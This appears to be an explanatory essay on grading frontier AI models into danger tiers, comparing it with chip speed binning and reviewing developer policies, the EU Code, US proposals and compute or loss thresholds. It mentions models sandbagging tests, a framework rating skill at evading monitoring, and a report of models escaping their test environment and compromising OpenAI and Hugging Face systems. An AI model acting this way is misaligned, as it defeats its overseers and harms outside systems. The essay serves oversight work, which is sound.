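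The costs are also guesses. Someone who thinks a model could cause human extinction can make $C_m$ so large that the rule restricts every model. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, face a similar choice about which of an AI company's uses of computing power a slowdown should limit. They would rather limit some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. They decide against counting everything a company does, partly because companies then couldn't use their remaining computing power for safety, though they note that such a rule would be simple and hard to evade.

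Using several safeguards with different costs, each with its own threshold, can soften the problem. If monitoring users costs a thousandth as much as a missed danger, then under the formula it is justified once the chance of danger reaches 0.1%. If withholding the model costs a ninth as much as a missed danger, it is justified only at 10%. A model with a 3% chance of being dangerous would therefore be released and monitored. This is a reason to have more than two tiers, and to put the boundaries where a new safeguard becomes worth its cost. Chip makers can instead put their boundaries wherever customers will pay more.

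### Combining several scores into one tier

A model has scores in biology, hacking and many other subjects, and a single tier has to combine them. Chip makers have the same problem with multi-core processors, which they can rate by the slowest core or by the sum of the cores' speeds. The two ratings can rank chips in opposite orders. A chip whose cores reach 3.1, 3.0, 3.0 and 2.7 GHz has a higher sum than one whose four cores all reach 2.9 GHz (11.8 against 11.6), but its slowest core is slower. The first chip is better for running four unrelated programs, and the second is better for a program whose parts wait for each other.

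An average across domains, the AI equivalent of the sum, is a poor measure of danger. A model that scores 90% in hacking and 10% in three other dangerous subjects averages 30%, but someone who wants to break into a hospital's computers needs only its hacking ability. Danger tiers should therefore be based on a model's highest-risk domain.

Within a domain, though, an attack usually has several steps, and the attacker has to complete all of them. The step at which the model helps least then limits the whole attack, much as the slowest core holds up a program. If $s_i$ is the model's score on step $i$, a combined measure would be:

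$$\text{danger} = \max_{\text{attacks}} \; \min_{i \,\in\, \text{attack}} s_i$$

Suppose the model scores 80% and 30% on the steps of one attack, and 65% and 60% on the steps of another. The measure gives 60%, the second attack's lowest score. Sartori and colleagues tried a similar combination for chips, rating each group of cores by its slowest core and then adding up the ratings. The AI version has a weakness the chip version lacks, because an attacker stuck on the 30% step might get help from a person or another model. Testers should leave out any step that attackers can easily do some other way.

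Taking the highest score also causes more false alarms as testers add domains. If each domain has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a model has a 10% chance of at least one when tested in ten domains and a 39% chance when tested in 50. Sartori and colleagues note a corresponding problem in chips, where the slowest core's rating predicts performance on unrelated programs less well as the number of cores grows.

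Some researchers would rather not combine the scores at all. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, tested 12 commercial models for chemical and biological danger and reported a profile of three results for each:

- how much dangerous knowledge the model discloses when asked directly
- how well it holds out against repeated attempts to get around its refusals
- how usable its harmful answers are when it does comply, together with how often it complies

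The three results were only weakly to moderately related across models. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted, and the models that resisted best gave answers that were no less usable when they gave in. Jin and colleagues also argue that adding the results together would be meaningless because they are in different units.

In Jin and colleagues' study, another AI model graded the answers and ranked them in roughly the same order as three human experts did. But on a 100-point scale, its scores were about 24 points higher than the experts' for resistance and 18 points higher for harm. The researchers therefore use the scores only to compare models. A tier boundary at 60 would mean very different things depending on whether a person or the AI judge did the grading.

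Capability may also be too narrow a basis for a tier. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) divides the risk that a model escapes human control into harmful motives, the ability to do harm, and skill at evading monitoring. The risk differed systematically across 13 leading models, and capability alone didn't explain the differences. Two equally capable models could therefore need different safeguards.

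Whether one tier is enough depends on the safeguard. A developer can block biology questions and leave hacking questions alone, as the different safeguards on Claude Fable and Claude Mythos show, so each filter can be set by the model's score in its own domain. Protection against theft can't be divided by domain. Someone who steals the weights gets all of the model's abilities, so the security tier has to be set by the most dangerous domain.

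### The tiers developers use

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies with published safety policies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) criticizes the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind policies for including little about who may get access to a dangerous capability once a model has it.

The European Union's version is the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The companies' entries below are based on their 2025 frameworks and on how they have applied them.

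| Scheme | Trigger | Margin | Who tests | If the result is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A High or Critical capability | Judgment, with no single figure | OpenAI, with some outside reviewers | Has applied High safeguards as a precaution |
| Anthropic | A capability threshold | The company must be able to rule the threshold out | Anthropic, with some outside reviewers | Has applied the stricter level as a precaution |
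| Google DeepMind | A critical capability level | Early-warning tests with alert thresholds | Google DeepMind, with outside experts as needed | A closer assessment and a response plan |
| EU Code | A measurable risk tier that the developer defines | Required, with no set figure | The developer and independent evaluators | No release until the developer judges the risk acceptable |

Anthropic applied its precautionary rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. It had ruled out that earlier models could significantly help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It could not rule this out for Opus 4, although it hadn't established that the model could give such help. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

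Both decisions follow the logic of the cost rule, since a small chance of a severe danger was enough to justify the safeguards. But "can't rule out" doesn't specify how large the chance is. One reader might take it to mean a 1% chance of danger and another 20%, and at a cost ratio of 9 to 1 those readings would lead to opposite decisions.

Precautionary grading also needs tests that some models can still fail. When every new model passes, the developer can't use them to rule anything out and has to rely on other evidence, as Anthropic did when it surveyed 16 of its researchers about Claude Opus 4.6. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator thezvi agreed with releasing that model at ASL-3 but thought Anthropic's process was breaking down and wasn't on track to grade Opus 5 reliably.

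### What the EU Code requires

Samwald and colleagues' text is the most explicit of these schemes about the margin. A developer that signs the Code must define tiers for each serious risk by what its models can do, and may also consider how they tend to behave. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The developer must also estimate when it will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier its models have reached so far.

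The margin has to allow for three sources of error, which makes it a more careful calculation than a chip maker's single guardband. First, the risk itself may change, for example if the model becomes more capable after the assessment. Second, the tests may not have brought out the model's full ability, and the developer can use the accuracy of similar past assessments as a guide. Third, people may get around safeguards or switch them off.

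The developer must report to the EU's AI Office how it elicited the model's abilities, and compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. It must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which lets officials check whether a low score came from a weak model or a broken test.

If the risk isn't acceptable, or soon won't be, the developer must add safeguards, restrict the model, withdraw it or not release it, as necessary, and then repeat the assessment. The developer must also state in its report the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for going ahead would no longer hold, which makes it easier to tell when a grade has expired.

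The Code's weakness is that each developer decides where the tiers go, how wide the margin is and how much risk is acceptable. Developers have to justify these choices to the AI Office, but two developers with identical models could justify different ones. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, still judged that the safety chapter went far beyond industry practice at the time.

One exemption is based on marginal risk. The Code's security requirements don't apply to a model that is less capable than some model whose weights are already public, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. But each more capable open release raises the level below which models are exempt.

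### American tests and a proposed hazard scale

At the federal level, the United States relies mainly on voluntary commitments. In August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of advanced models but, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), chose not to publish it. Keeping test questions secret makes sense, since developers could otherwise train models on them, but the case for keeping the tiers secret seems weaker. Someone buying a processor can look up what 2.8 GHz means, but nobody outside the government and the companies can check what a model had to do to pass.

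*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would make testing compulsory. In all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act goes furthest, because developers would need approval before each release. The White House's AI task force has meanwhile told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31.

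*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a common hazard scale. Government scientists and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would define the levels and the safeguards each level requires. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would check the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to their models, and test whether the safeguards match the risk.

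The proposal bases its scale on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear hazards and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety levels for laboratories. A shared scale would fix the main weakness of the EU Code, since identical models would get the same grade whoever made them. But nuclear facilities are easier to grade than AI models. Officials can calculate how much of each radioactive material a facility holds and base its category largely on that, just as they can calculate a chip's peak performance under export rules. Examiners would still have to search for an AI model's worst case, and the proposal doesn't specify a safety margin or what to do when they can't tell which level a model belongs to.

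### Measured capability or training computation

Regulators have mostly set thresholds by the amount of computation used in training, because it is easier to measure than capability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at $10^{26}$.

A developer can calculate a model's training computation before training starts, no model can sandbag it, and interpreting it takes no expertise. But it has become a poor way to grade models. In *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, the Chinese technology publication 机器之心 (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, and many of them with far fewer. A rule that regulated only models above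 $10^{26}$ would have missed these models, including some that advanced the state of the art.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored ones may soon be enough to train dangerous models. A reply pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's very strongest models to have used more. Both can be right, and the threshold would still be a poor guide to which models are dangerous.

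A newer candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Anthropic's chief science officer responded by publishing the company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

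Loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. Tiers based on loss would have put both models in the same grade.

Both measures are more useful for deciding which models need a full evaluation, much as Lee and colleagues used ring oscillators only to choose which speed test to run first. The EU largely does this already. It presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations is risky, and the developer then assesses what the model can do. The threshold for a full evaluation should be well below the level of real danger, because nobody will test the models that fall under it and an extra evaluation is a much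 smaller burden than a needless restriction.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability rather than by such numbers, and says the boundary changes with a system's tools, permissions and surroundings. This definition is closer to what regulators care about, but somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rules apply to it.

### Developers grading their own models

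Chip makers also grade their own products, but their customers can find out when a grade is wrong, as they did with Intel's 1.13 GHz Pentium III. A developer that grades a dangerous model too low may not find out until someone misuses it, and much of the harm then falls on other people. The developer therefore bears most of $C_r$, the cost of restricting a safe model, through lost sales, but only part of $C_m$, the cost of missing a dangerous one. If $C_m$ is 99 times $C_r$ for society but the developer bears only a tenth of $C_m$, its own threshold for restricting the model is about 9% instead of 1%, even if its testing is honest.

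Outside checks have been limited. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that even the strongest companies lacked the independent oversight such systems need. Some developers have since given outside reviewers more access. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examines one part of an Anthropic risk report. METR saw a draft of the company's internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions. But Anthropic's report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including the company's own tests of how well models do AI research, so readers without METR's access can't repeat the check.

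Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plans to give evaluators from several independent organizations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to strengthen the public institutions that test models before release and to support independent assessments. The EU Code already requires developers to give outside evaluators free access, after release, to the most capable version of a model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

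Independent evaluators have incentives of their own. An evaluator that depends on developers for work may avoid giving them bad news, and a government examiner who would be blamed for a disaster may restrict systems too much. Several evaluators with different sources of funding are less likely to share a bias, which supports Anthropic's plan to use more than one.

Graders also need to test models before they are released. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and the November model is markedly more capable than Claude Fable 5.2. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) discusses another unreleased model, which scored 62.8% on a test of whether it could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. A tier that applies only to released models would leave out models that a company's staff may already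 be using.

Testing an AI model can be dangerous to other systems, whereas a chip under test can at worst damage itself. To measure hacking ability fully, OpenAI ran models with reduced safeguards, and the models broke out of their test environment and compromised parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Developers therefore need to give each ungraded model a provisional tier, based on a forecast of its abilities, with enough security to contain it if it does better than expected. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, has separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release, beginning with sandboxes (sealed-off environments for running a model).

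### Designing a product to fall just under a threshold

When crossing a boundary brings more restrictions, companies have a reason to stay just below it. Nvidia designed its H20 chip for China after the United States tightened its export rules in 2023. The chip performs 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a total processing performance of 2,368. One of the restricted categories begins at 2,400, about 1% higher. The H20 also has a large, fast memory, which is valuable for running trained AI models but doesn't count toward the total. The January 2026 rule on sales to China also limits memory bandwidth.

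Developers can stay under a threshold legitimately. If a developer removes dangerous material from a model's training and the model really can't help with an attack, the tier has worked as intended. The problem is when the measured quantity goes down but the danger doesn't. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. They could also use the waiting time to find better training methods that would make their next model more capable at the same loss.

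A developer can also exploit random error. Suppose a model's true score is 61%, the danger level is 60%, and test results vary with a standard deviation of 3 points. The model has a 37% chance of scoring below 60% in one test. If the developer can test it three times and report only the lowest result, the chance rises to 75%. A rule that counts the highest result, or that makes the developer register each test in advance, removes this advantage.

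A wider margin protects against honest errors but does less to prevent gaming. If testers restrict every model that scores above 53%, developers will aim for 52%. A cluster of models just below the boundary suggests that some developers have lowered their models' scores without making the models less dangerous. Testers should examine those models most closely, using new tasks that the developers haven't seen.

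Auditors have the same difficulty with a company's records. Under a proposal to slow AI development by limiting the computing power used to make models more capable, a company could relabel that work as something else. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) argues that ordinary logs wouldn't be reliable enough under such pressure, but that additional checks could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to deceive the auditors. A regulator could use an estimate like that to set the margin. No one has a comparable figure for how far a determined developer could lower a model's score on a capability test without making the model less dangerous.
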